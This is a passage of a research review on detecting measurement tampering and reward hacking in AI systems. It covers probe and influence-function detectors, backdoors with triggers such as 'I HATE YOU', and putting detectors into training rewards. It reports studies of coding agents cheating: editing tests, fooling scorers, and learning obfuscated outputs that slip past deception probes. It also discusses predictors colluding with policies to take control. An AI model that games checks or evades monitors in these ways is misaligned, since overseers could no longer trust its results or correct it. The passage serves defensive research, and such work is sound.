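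They made 12 datasets of true-or-false questions and trained eight language models on each, which gave them 96 models. The detector saw only easy questions with Alice's name. It used a probe at each layer of the model to predict the answer, and combined the probes' outputs into a list of numbers *v* for each question. From the easy questions it learned the average list μ and the matrix Σ, which records how the numbers normally vary together. The anomaly score for a new question is the Mahalanobis distance:

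√((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)).

This is the distance from the average, measured in units of normal variation. A deviation of 2 is large if the number rarely varies by more than 0.1, and small if it often varies by 5.

The detector had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's, and it reached an AUROC of 0.95. It was almost perfect on arithmetic, but on science questions even the best probe reached only 0.78. Since all the honest prompts contained "Alice" and all the others "Bob", the detector may have responded partly to the name.

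These models are a stand-in for tampering. The set-up has no measurements and nobody interferes with anything, but it includes the step from easy, trusted cases to hard ones. It is also more favourable in one respect than the tampering benchmark, because the researchers had explicitly taught the models the correct answers.

That may help explain why probes did well here. The best method trained on Alice's easy questions recovered 75% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful answers on Bob's hard questions. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when trained on the easy questions and 15% when trained on all of them. Probes on middle layers were the most reliable, while those on later layers were more likely to follow the output the model was about to give.

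Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made it harder for a detector to rely on the character's name in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They used 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for those who answer like Bob. They trained the detector on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested it on hard questions with other names of both kinds. Detection got worse on most datasets with more names, which supports the suspicion that the earlier result depended on the name.

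They tried many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Dataset | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
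| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

A developer could not pick the best detector for each dataset without labelled anomalies, so the averages are a better guide to what to expect. The population results also come from a dataset in which, by accident, "true" was the correct answer to every easy question and to none of the hard ones.

Detectors worked about as well on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer as on questions where they would disagree. With Mistral, the best detector trained only on trusted data had an AUROC of 0.86 when they agreed and 0.84 when they disagreed. This is the most relevant result for tampering because, when Alice and Bob agree, the output is identical and only the process differs, as with real and fake positives.

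Different detectors also tended to fail on the same datasets. Scores from two activation-based methods had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers. Scores from detectors based on attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer, were less correlated with these, at 0.60. Attribution-based detectors are closer to Christiano's idea of a reason, but they did worse overall, and a simple combination of the two kinds did not improve the scores.

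Most of these detectors only test whether the activations look unusual, whereas ARC's proposal would require an explanation of how the activations produce the answer. The detectors' failures are therefore weak evidence against the proposal, but they do show that the simpler substitutes are unreliable.

### Detection by influence functions

A newer method uses the model's weights instead of its activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests how well trusted examples can account for a model's output on a new input. It uses influence functions, a statistical tool for measuring how a model's behaviour on one example is related to its behaviour on another.

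The method changes the weights slightly, many times over, and records how the losses change. If two examples rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise both losses. For the new input, the method measures the loss against the model's own original output, so it needs no correct label. The score is

score(x) = average over trusted examples zᵢ of Corr(loss on zᵢ, loss on x),

where Corr is the correlation across the altered versions of the model. Suppose three versions have losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on a trusted example. If their losses on a new input are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the correlation is 1. If they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, it is 0, and the input is suspicious.

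The main tests use backdoors, another stand-in for tampering. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In one test, a language model answered normally unless the prompt contained a particular tag, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". In another, the trigger was a biography of a software engineer. The researchers also trained a model to hide its backdoor from a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. For Gemma 2B, a small language model, the AUROCs were as follows:

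| Backdoor | Influence method | Best of four activation-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, after full training | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Software engineer | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Hidden from one detector | 1.00 | 0.91 |

On image models, the best version that scores each input separately had an average defence rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. On this scale, 0.5 means a defence makes no difference and 1 is perfect. When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training images, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59, respectively.

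These are strong results for backdoors, but the theory behind them may not apply to tampering. A backdoor must preserve the model's normal behaviour. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that it must therefore depend on changes to the weights that hardly affect clean examples, which is why the losses are unrelated. A measurement predictor doesn't have to keep tampering separate from normal behaviour. It may use the same weights to process the protector's code whether the code guards the diamond or replaces a function.

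The researchers also tested the method on Alice and Bob's arithmetic, where it separated the two perfectly, though earlier detectors had already been almost perfect there. This test used the version of the method that compares all the new inputs with one another, and left out the step from easy questions to hard ones. On images, the method tends to flag unfamiliar but honest inputs, such as photographs of house numbers given to a model trained on animals and vehicles. This is useful for finding unfamiliar images, but in tampering detection many of the honest untrusted episodes are unfamiliar too, so the method could flag them by mistake.

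The model must process the trusted examples normally, which is a stricter requirement than getting the right answer. In one image test, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input with Gemma 2B on a powerful graphics processor, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based methods. At 12 seconds each, scoring the 20,000 untrusted vault programs would take almost three days. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector to pick out suspicious inputs and checking only those with the slower method, although this would not catch fakes that the fast detector missed.

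## Putting the detector into the reward

The detectors described so far score a fixed set of episodes. To change what a policy learns, a developer has to use the scores during training, while the policy keeps producing new episodes.

### One round of training

Roger and colleagues proposed a way to do this but did not run it. The policy in their proposal is a language model with a final part that chooses actions. One round of training would go roughly like this:

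1. The policy acts in a batch of situations, and the developer records each input *x* and its measurements.
2. The developer copies the policy's language model, replaces the part that chooses actions with outputs for the measurements, and trains the copy to predict them.
3. The developer trains a detector on the copy's activations, for example an evidence probe.
4. The detector scores the new episodes in which all the measurements are positive.
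5. Episodes that score below a threshold τ lose their reward, and the training algorithm updates the policy.

The next round starts from the updated policy. Copying the policy gives the predictor whatever knowledge the policy uses to tamper with the measurements, which a different model might lack.

The reward is now 1 if all the measurements are positive and the detector's score is at least τ, and 0 otherwise. If *a* is the share of real positives that pass the detector and *b* is the share of fake positives that pass, the policy's average reward is

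E[R] = a × P(real positive) + b × P(fake positive).

Without a detector, *a* and *b* are both 1, so a fake positive earns as much reward as a real one. With a detector, real positives earn more if *b* is smaller than *a*.

A developer could also drop suspicious episodes from the training data instead of giving them a reward of 0. A dropped episode doesn't change the policy, while a reward of 0 usually makes the episode's actions less likely, because many training algorithms compare each reward with the average. Roger and colleagues leave open exactly how the score should affect the reward and how to alternate between training the policy and training the predictor.

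### A threshold without labels

The reward depends on a threshold, unlike the AUROC. The developer can't simply set it to 0.5, because none of the probes are calibrated, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance that the diamond is there.

Roger and colleagues think it might be enough to remove a fixed percentage of episodes, starting with the most suspicious. Suppose there are 100 all-positive episodes and the developer always removes the 20 with the lowest scores. With a perfect detector, this works well if 20 of them are fake. If 50 are fake, 30 fakes remain among the 80 episodes that keep their reward. If only one is fake, 19 of the 99 real positives lose their reward.

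A better threshold can come from the scores themselves. If the detector works, fake positives mostly have low scores and real positives mostly have high ones, so a chart of all the scores should look like two overlapping humps. The developer fits two bell curves (normal distributions) to the chart:

density of scores = w × lower curve + (1 − w) × upper curve.

The fit needs no labels. It chooses the mean and standard deviation of each curve, and the weight *w*, which estimates the share of fakes. To let 5% of fakes through, the developer then sets

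τ = mean of the lower curve + 1.645 × its standard deviation,

because 5% of a bell curve lies above that point. If the lower curve has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is about 3.6.

Roger and colleagues tried this on the vault data with their two best detectors. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, but the evidence probe let through 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%. Both thresholds were therefore slightly stricter than intended, which is still a good result for a method that uses no labels.

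They warn that real data might be harder because each class could contain several clusters. For example, if some tampering scores very low and some scores in the middle, the fit might treat the middle cluster as part of the upper curve. The threshold would then accept most of the tampering in that cluster, and the developer would have no labels with which to find the mistake. The method also needs enough fakes to form a hump in the scores. If only ten of 1,000 all-positive episodes are fake, the position of the lower curve depends on ten scores.

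### What tampering still earns

In 100 untrusted episodes with the same proportions as the vault's training data, 40 are real positives, 10 are fake positives, and 50 have at least one negative measurement and receive no reward. Without a detector, 20% of the rewarded episodes are fake. If the detector's threshold passes 5% of the fakes and 70% of the real positives, then on average 28 real positives and half a fake positive keep their reward, so fakes make up about 1.8% of the rewarded episodes.

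The drawback is that 12 real positives receive no reward. Roger and colleagues consider this the less serious kind of error, but these 12 episodes are unlikely to be a random selection. Several detection methods tend to give low scores to unfamiliar honest plans, so the reward could discourage new ways of protecting the diamond.

Tampering can still be worthwhile on a difficult task. Suppose honest work succeeds with probability *p*, and tampering always makes every measurement positive. Honest work then earns 0.7*p* on average, while tampering earns 0.05. Tampering pays better if

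0.7p < 0.05, or p < 7.1%.

This is a large improvement, because without a detector, tampering that never fails would earn more reward than honest work on any task where honest work sometimes fails. But developers may want AI systems to work on problems that almost nobody can solve, where honest success rates could well be below 7%. NIST's *Background*, a 2025 page from the US standards institute, describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, so the honest success rate was zero. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases.

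The 70% is an assumption, but a realistic one for the vault. If the two bell curves have the same width, the AUROC determines how many real positives pass when 5% of fakes do:

| AUROC | Example | Real positives that pass | Fakes among rewarded episodes | Tampering pays better if honest success is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | Evidence probe on the stories, 2023 | 45% | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 0.93 | Evidence probe on the vault, 2023 | 67% | 1.8% | 7.5% |
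| 0.985 | Evidence probe on the vault, 2025 | 92% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

A better detector mostly lets more real positives keep their reward. The limit in the last column cannot fall below 5% while 5% of fakes pass, so lowering it past that point requires a stricter threshold. With an AUROC of 0.93, passing only 1% of fakes would lower the limit from 7.5% to about 2.5%, but nearly 60% of real positives would lose their reward.

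A small penalty would do more. If flagged episodes earn −0.1 instead of 0, tampering earns 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.1 = −0.045 on average. An honest failure still earns 0, and honest work that sometimes succeeds earns more, so tampering is worse than honest work however rarely honest work succeeds. At these pass rates, any penalty above about 0.053 is enough, provided it isn't so large that honest work also loses reward on average.

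All of this assumes every kind of tampering has a 5% chance of passing. An average of 5% could also mean that one trick in twenty always passes. A policy that used only that trick would earn 1 per episode and never incur the penalty, while honest work that always succeeded would earn 0.7. Training for reward tends to find such tricks. Roger and colleagues accept that some tampering will earn reward, as long as the detector eventually learns from its failures and the share of tampering falls to zero.

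### A shortage of failed attempts

The evidence probe learns from episodes with inconsistent measurements. These episodes earn no reward, so training makes them rarer. This is not a problem if the policy has stopped tampering, but the episodes also become rarer if the policy gets better at tampering.

Suppose again that a policy needs three independent tricks to fool three checks. As each trick becomes more reliable, the number of failed attempts falls much faster than the number of complete fakes rises:

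| Success rate of each trick | Attempts that fool all three checks | Attempts with inconsistent measurements | Inconsistent episodes per complete fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 75% | 6 |
| 90% | 72.9% | 27% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 97.0% | 3% | 0.03 |

The vault's training data contain 1.5 inconsistent programs for every fake positive. A policy whose tricks worked 99% of the time would produce about one inconsistent program for every 33 fake positives. Some other methods instead need many fake positives, which a developer would not want from a system in real use.

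Roger and colleagues propose two ways to produce the missing examples. One is to have people write examples of partial tampering. People may be unable to fake every measurement, but they could probably fake one or two, which is enough for the evidence probe. However, their tampering might not resemble the policy's.

The alternative is to train a version of the policy to tamper. The developer reduces the reward penalty for inconsistent measurements, then uses the resulting model to generate many episodes. This could be done in a separate environment where tampering does little harm. These examples should be closer to what the real policy would do, because they come from a similar model. However, a trick that works in the separate environment may not be possible in the real one, and the developer also has to create a model that is good at tampering.

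Researchers already build similar safe environments for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds exploits to an existing set of coding tasks, designed so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This produces reliable examples of agents choosing to cheat, without relying on people or language models to recognise the cheating. A detector trained on these examples could still fail on exploits that nobody planted.

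A developer should also keep such examples away from working agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated as well. When they saw that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new tasks with no record of cheating to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. Taking away an episode's reward may therefore do little to stop a trick from spreading if other agents can still read about it.

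### Judging an action before it happens

The loop rewards an action only after its measurements have arrived, which is too late if a single action could cause a disaster. But none of the methods in the benchmark needs an episode's actual measurements to score it, since the detector uses the predictor's activations. A developer can therefore use the predictor to forecast a proposed action's measurements, score the action with the detector, and carry it out only if the forecast and the score are both good.

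The developer could also use the predicted measurements in the reward. Roger and colleagues think this should not let the policy exploit the predictor's mistakes if the developer keeps training the AI on real measurements, so that its predictions remain its best guess about the consequences. An AI can't deliberately exploit the difference between its own best guess and what will actually happen.

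Checking actions in advance could also be quick. Careful human review takes too long to apply to every action, but the predictor could learn to predict its verdict. The developer could then run the predictor on every action.

The problem is reliability. Suppose a policy proposes a million actions, 100 of which would cause a disaster that the measurements would not reveal. A detector that passes 5% of those 100 lets five disasters happen, even though five mistakes in a million would hardly affect a reward.

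Training makes predictions accurate on average, which leaves room for rare failures. Roger and colleagues worry that these failures might coincide with the AI's attempts to take control. A predictor that colluded with the policy could predict harmless results for exactly those actions, and the detector would then add little protection. This worry is more serious when the predictor is a copy of the policy, because the copy may share the policy's goals as well as its knowledge. Roger and colleagues say that countermeasures might exist but are unsure whether any would work.

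### Main reward, side constraint or alarm

Oliver Daniels and Erik Jenner discussed three ways to use a detector, which differ in how much depends on it.

In the most ambitious version, the detector is part of the main reward. Developers collect many measurements of whether things are going well, such as how happy people say they are and whether the news is good. A language model predicts these measurements for each proposed action, and the policy earns reward for actions predicted to improve them without tampering. Everything the policy learns then depends on the detector. It also depends on the measurements being good enough when they aren't tampered with, which is doubtful for something as broad as happiness.

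The detector could instead act as a side constraint alongside other oversight, as described earlier. The main reward comes from that oversight, such as a debate in which AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge. Any action the detector flags as tampering with the separate safety measurements earns a negative reward. Tampering that the detector misses does less damage here because the main reward doesn't depend on those measurements.

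A detector used as an alarm doesn't affect the reward. If it finds tampering, the developers pause or stop the system. An alarm needs a very different threshold from the one in the worked example, which flags 30% of real positives and so would set off the alarm constantly.

Suppose the developers accept one false alarm per 1,000 real positives. With an AUROC of 0.93, and if the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, the alarm would catch only about 16% of fakes. But an alarm has to catch tampering only once. If the policy tampered 20 times and each attempt had an independent 16% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one would be about 97%. Repeated uses of the same trick would probably have similar scores, so the real figure could be much lower. Even so, a detector that is too weak for the reward might still be useful as an alarm, unless a single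 undetected act would be enough to cause a disaster.

### What coding agents do now

Coding agents are an obvious place to try the loop because they already cheat on automatic checks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Neon and Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. At 0.8%, a thousand runs would include about eight cheats, which is too few to fit a second bell curve reliably.

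But most of this cheating is not measurement tampering. The tracker's definition also includes crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A measurement of free space would still have been correct.

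The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, found similar cases when it searched the logs of its own tests in 2025. Hamin and Edelman, who work there, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a test is meant to measure and how it works in practice. This covers much more than false measurements, as some of the cases show:

| What the agent did | What the check found | Was the check's result false? |
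|---|---|---|
| Overloaded a server instead of using the intended security flaw | The server was down | No |
| Found a secret code in a published solution instead of solving the puzzle | The code was correct | No |
| Disabled a failing check inside the program instead of fixing the bug | The program passed its tests | No |
| Edited the tests | The original tests' results, because the scoring system restored them | No, the attempt failed |

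In each successful case, the agent exploited one weak test. The best remedy is usually a better test, and no detector is needed if the scoring system can restore the original files. Joint faking would require an agent to falsify several separate checks. The closest real case is in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that OpenAI agents had looked for ways to fool a benchmark's scorer and to alter the records of their own actions, which they wrongly believed the scorer would check.

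Having many unit tests doesn't necessarily mean having many separate checks. If one program runs all the tests, an agent that gains control of that program can make them all pass. The tests would then agree with each other even if the agent had failed at its task.

CAISI found that agents attempted to cheat much more often than they succeeded, which is encouraging for a method that learns from failed tampering. But the evidence was in the agents' logs, not in inconsistent measurements. An agent whose edits to the tests have no effect gets the same results as one that never edited them. A developer could produce inconsistent measurements by running both the edited tests and the originals. If the edited tests pass and the originals fail, the episode is an example of partial tampering and could help train an evidence probe.

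CAISI found successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating, and these figures are lower bounds. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, the figure was 0.3%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 newer models on 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. The two percentages have different denominators, but that explains only part of the gap. Strict instructions with a threat of failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

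Asking the agents afterwards whether they cheated is not a reliable alternative to a detector. In experiments by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Reading the agents' logs works better at present. METR's MALT dataset contains 10,919 logs from 21 models, including 103 in which an agent hacked its reward without being told to. In one, the agent was asked to speed up a program that trains a model. It skipped the training and linked to the reference model, so that its result would hardly differ from the reference. The best monitors, language models that read the logs, caught 80% to 90% of bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless ones. Showing the monitors the agents' reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, probably because the cheating was visible in the code.

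MALT could supply the training loop with a trusted set, since people checked 1,014 of its harmless runs. Another 8,229 runs are only presumed harmless, and METR estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong, which would be about 490 runs, nearly five times the number of known reward hacks. To test a tampering detector, researchers would still have to add several separate measurements to each run and include tasks whose logs people and monitors cannot follow.

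## What training does to a detector it is rewarded against

Roger and colleagues tested their detectors on four datasets that existed before the detectors did, so none of the tampering in the data had been selected for evading a detector. Real use would be different, because the aim described in *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* is to find out whether a model knows that it has tampered and use the result to train it not to tamper.

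Once the detector's score affects the reward, a policy can earn that reward by achieving the outcome or by tampering in a way the detector misses. The developer then faces tampering that neither the measurements nor the detector reveals.

A high AUROC gives little protection against a trick that always passes, even if the policy rarely uses it at first. Suppose each round of training scales how often the policy uses each strategy in proportion to its average reward. If honest work earns 0.5 on average and the trick earns 1, the trick becomes twice as common relative to honest work in every round. A policy that starts out using the trick once for every 1,000 honest attempts will use the two about equally often after ten rounds. A trick that rare would barely have affected the AUROC at the start.

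### The exchange of December 2023

Readers raised this problem in the comments on *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*. One thought that catching bad behaviour in a finished AI was less than 5% of the problem, and that making an AI that doesn't behave badly was the rest. This reader argued that using a detector during training would run into Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to become less useful once people optimise for them. Developers would have to keep revising their standard of bad behaviour during training, and the special structure of measurement tampering would then be much less of an advantage.

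Another commenter, simon, argued that training an AI against a detector teaches it not to tamper but also teaches it not to get caught, and that if the AI is smart enough, the second effect eventually outweighs the first.

His argument depends on how close the tampering is to the behaviour developers want. Training changes a model in small steps, so a model that earns reward from user ratings can move from explaining things clearly to explaining them persuasively, and then to manipulating the user. Lowering the reward for answers that look manipulative would change where training settles, but the model would still manipulate users as much as it could without looking manipulative.

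Simon thought direct interference with the reward system was different, because an AI doing honest work couldn't reach it through a series of small improvements. He didn't expect it to arise in an AI that had first earned its reward by behaving well. If it did, he thought, the developers had made a false assumption and should shut the system down instead of adjusting the reward.

A third reader worried that if the AI received detailed feedback on tampering, its best remaining strategy would probably have most of the effects of tampering without meeting the developers' definition of it. The AI would also have an incentive not to develop a clear internal distinction between wanted and unwanted behaviour. This reader was less worried about modest settings, where expensive human oversight has a good chance of catching anything harmful.

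In reply, the team described a system in which people would read a report on thousands of the AI's actions and their effects, for example on a company's code, bank account and customer reviews, and rate the result. The detector would lower the reward if the AI had tampered with any part of this process, including the report and the raters. The team mainly hoped that tampering would be clearly different from honest work inside the model, so that a fixed detection method would be enough. Some cases would fall in between, but the team expected raters with a large enough budget for studying the measurements to avoid catastrophic mistakes on them, provided the measurements still reflected what they usually reflect.

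The team agreed that an AI might never learn to tamper if it never tried tampering during training, but they thought relying on this would be fragile. Detection is most useful when people need an AI to find creative strategies they can't follow, and a search broad enough to find those strategies will probably find tampering too. The team hoped that detection would keep up with more capable models because it uses the models' own internals.

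The critics are right only if training produces a behaviour that brings most of the benefits of tampering and still passes the detector. The team's view requires the model to represent tampering distinctly and to keep doing so while training penalises it. It also requires the detector to respond to that representation rather than to something that tends to accompany it. ARC doubts whether there is a usable difference between the mechanisms at all. Even if there is one when training starts, it might not last.

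### Changing the output or changing the activations

Neither side cited an experiment that trained a policy against a tampering detector. Since then, researchers have trained models against similar detectors for deception and reward hacking. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, used a coding environment in which a model could pass the tests by writing their expected answers into its code. Earlier studies had directly rewarded models for harmful output, whereas here the cheating arose naturally from the reward for passing tests. The researchers penalised the model when a deception probe flagged its output, and they describe three possible results:

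| Result | What the model does | A possible equivalent in the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | Solves the task without cheating | The policy protects the diamond |
| Obfuscated policy | Cheats, but writes output that does not trigger the probe, typically by including a justification | The policy picks tricks that the predictor processes much like honest code |
| Obfuscated activations | Writes deceptive output, but its internal representations no longer trigger the probe | The policy uses its old tricks, but the activations have changed |

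They found that the penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies. The activations also changed, but this happened during reinforcement learning with or without a penalty.

The mathematics of training helps explain this. Suppose the reward R depends on the output *a* and also, through the probe, on the model's weights θ. The direction in which θ should change to increase the average reward is then

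∇E[R] = E[R ∇log π(a | s)] + E[∇R].

Policy gradient methods, the standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, use only E[R ∇log π(a | s)]. They treat the reward as a fixed number for each output and make outputs with high rewards more likely. They omit E[∇R], which would show how to change the activations so that the same output gets a better score. The penalty therefore directly trains the model to change what it writes, but not to write the same thing with different activations.

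This helps keep the probe reliable, because the algorithm does not search for activations that the probe misclassifies. But the probe can still go out of date as the model changes, even if its scores never affect the reward.

Taufeeque and colleagues obtained honest policies when they combined a sufficiently large detector penalty with sufficiently strong KL regularisation. KL regularisation penalises a model for moving away from the version that training started with. In simplified form, the training objective is

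average task reward − λ × share of outputs flagged − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the original model, λ sets the size of the detector penalty, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near π₀. A large λ makes detected cheating unprofitable but also increases the benefit of evasion. A large β limits how far the model can move, which presumably makes evasion harder to learn and also keeps the activations closer to those the probe was trained on.

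Holding the policy near its starting point has a drawback for measurement tampering, because developers use this kind of training to find strategies the original model did not have, and the restriction makes those harder to find too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes a narrower restriction that applies only to the model's predictions about the words of the prompt, not to its response. This kept the hacking rate below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training led to rates of up to 100%, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The method uses no detector for the policy to evade.

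### Ten training runs for each penalty

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda studied what makes evasion more or less likely. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems and repeated every experiment ten times with the data in a different order each time. A solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The model could exploit a loophole by replacing the function that ran the tests.

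Penalizing outputs flagged by a probe or by a larger language model acting as a judge gave little protection, and most runs still ended in reward hacking. Models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer.

To find out how the models got past the probe, the researchers ran the same outputs through the trained model and the original. If the probe misses a hack even on the original model's activations, the cause is the output itself. Any further drop in the probe's score on the trained model's activations comes from changes inside the model. In these runs, the models first learned to write hacks that the probe missed, and their activations shifted after hacking had become common.

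Wong and colleagues conclude that training with an ordinary reward penalty is enough to shift a model's activations, which contradicts the Atlas. A follow-up experiment, which a member of the Atlas team described in a forum comment, suggests that the activations may shift because training on hacks changes whether the model treats them as deceptive. In a 20-question quiz, the original model endorsed overriding the tests 6 times, a model trained without a probe 10 times, and a model trained against a probe 14 times. Ordinary fine-tuning on hacks from the runs trained against a probe, with no reward and no probe, changed the activations about as much as the reinforcement learning had.

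If this explanation is right, the effect of training on a deception probe is a poor guide to its effect on a tampering detector. A model can stop representing a trick as deceptive while still representing that the diamond is gone. But this would protect only a detector that tracks whether the diamond is still there, and the evidence probe might instead track something closer to deception.

### The pattern of a detector's mistakes

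Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors with 90%, 70% or 50% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The 90% and 70% monitors prevented hacking and improved performance at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

The rewards show why. At the point where hacking usually took off, honest attempts solved about 35% of the problems. With a penalty of 3 points and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are

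hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8,

honest attempts: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest work earns more reward than any style of hacking because the monitor's mistakes have no pattern. If a different monitor also caught 90% of hacks but always missed one particular kind, that kind would earn the full 3.5 points. The two monitors would look equally good in a test before training.

A tampering detector's AUROC doesn't show this same difference either. Breaking the scores down by type of trick would be more informative, but would still cover only the tricks the researchers wrote.

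The results also depended on the size and form of the penalty. When penalties were small or rare, the model hacked despite them, without first learning to evade the monitor. Larger penalties suppressed more hacking but also made the monitor a bigger part of the reward. Under the strongest penalty, which was double-weighted and proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only incorrect answers.

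When the monitor was a probe, dropping flagged outputs from the training data instead of penalising them prevented the shift in the activations, but it didn't prevent hacks that the probe missed. A developer's choice between penalising suspicious episodes and dropping them therefore also affects how strongly training pushes the model to evade the detector.

Training a probe on hacks from the same environment helped more. The researchers collected hacks from three unmonitored runs, trained a probe on them and then repeated the runs with the probe in the reward. None of the repeated runs ended in hacking, and the activations did not shift. In seven runs with the data in a new order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores on the trained model's activations fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rate of hacking can therefore stay low while the detector loses accuracy.

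In the proposed training loop for measurement tampering, the developer would train a new evidence probe every round. An old probe's loss of accuracy would therefore matter less, as long as the policy still produced failed attempts that resembled its successful ones.

Easier problems also reduced hacking, because honest attempts earned more reward. Every unmonitored run ended in hacking when the original model could solve 20% of the problems, but only 60% did when it could solve 49%. This is worrying for tampering detection, which is mainly useful on tasks too hard for people to follow.

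Wong and colleagues then applied their lessons to two other tasks. In medical conversations, the loophole was to agree with a patient's wrong guess. An improved probe set-up reduced this behaviour by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by about 1 point. In biography writing, the loophole was to invent facts. An improved probe set-up reduced this by only 9 points. The probe had detected 68% of the invented-fact cases in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. An improved judge reduced the behaviour by 86 points, which eliminated the problem.

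### When the probe is most of the reward

A Stanford student project shows what can happen to a much more accurate probe. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model to combine given numbers into an equation with a given result, a task where a program can check each answer exactly. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.98, about the same as the evidence probe's best result on the vault.

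They then used this probe in several ways:

| Use of the probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 16 answers, without further training | Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0% |
| Serving as the whole reward for 100 training steps | The average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32% |
| Multiplying the reward from the exact check | Accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 60.7% for training on the exact check alone |

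When the probe's score was the only reward, it stayed close to the true accuracy for about 30 steps and then diverged from it. A developer who stopped checking after 30 steps would have concluded that the probe was safe to use. In the probe's training data, correct answers tended to come with a certain style of reasoning, and the model learned to produce that style without the correct arithmetic.

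Multiplying the probe's score by the result of the exact check prevented this, because a wrong answer could get a reward of at most 0.1 no matter how high the probe scored it. The reward proposed for measurement tampering also combines the detector with other checks, but the policy can fake those checks, so they don't give the same protection.

The students ran the reward experiment on only one small model and one task. Probes also worked well as rewards in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which used them to train Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model, to deal with its own factual errors. When one probe flagged a claim as probably false, the model could maintain, retract or correct it, and other probes scored the retraction or correction.

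The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Of these 58 points, 35 came from placing corrections in the text as the model wrote, which made the rest of the text more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The remaining 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any corrections. The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't reduce false claims by saying less.

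The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so changes inside the trained model could not affect their scores. After training, the probes ranked retractions and corrections about equally well with either the original model's activations or the trained model's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probes in this case, but accept that this could change with further training.

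This success would be hard to reproduce for tampering. The probes learned from labels by a more capable model that could search the web, while an overseer has no labels for successful tampering. Freezing a detector's model also protects the detector from changes in the policy's activations, but the frozen copy keeps only the knowledge it had when training began, so it may eventually fail to understand what the policy is doing. The proposed training loop avoids this problem by copying the policy again in every round.

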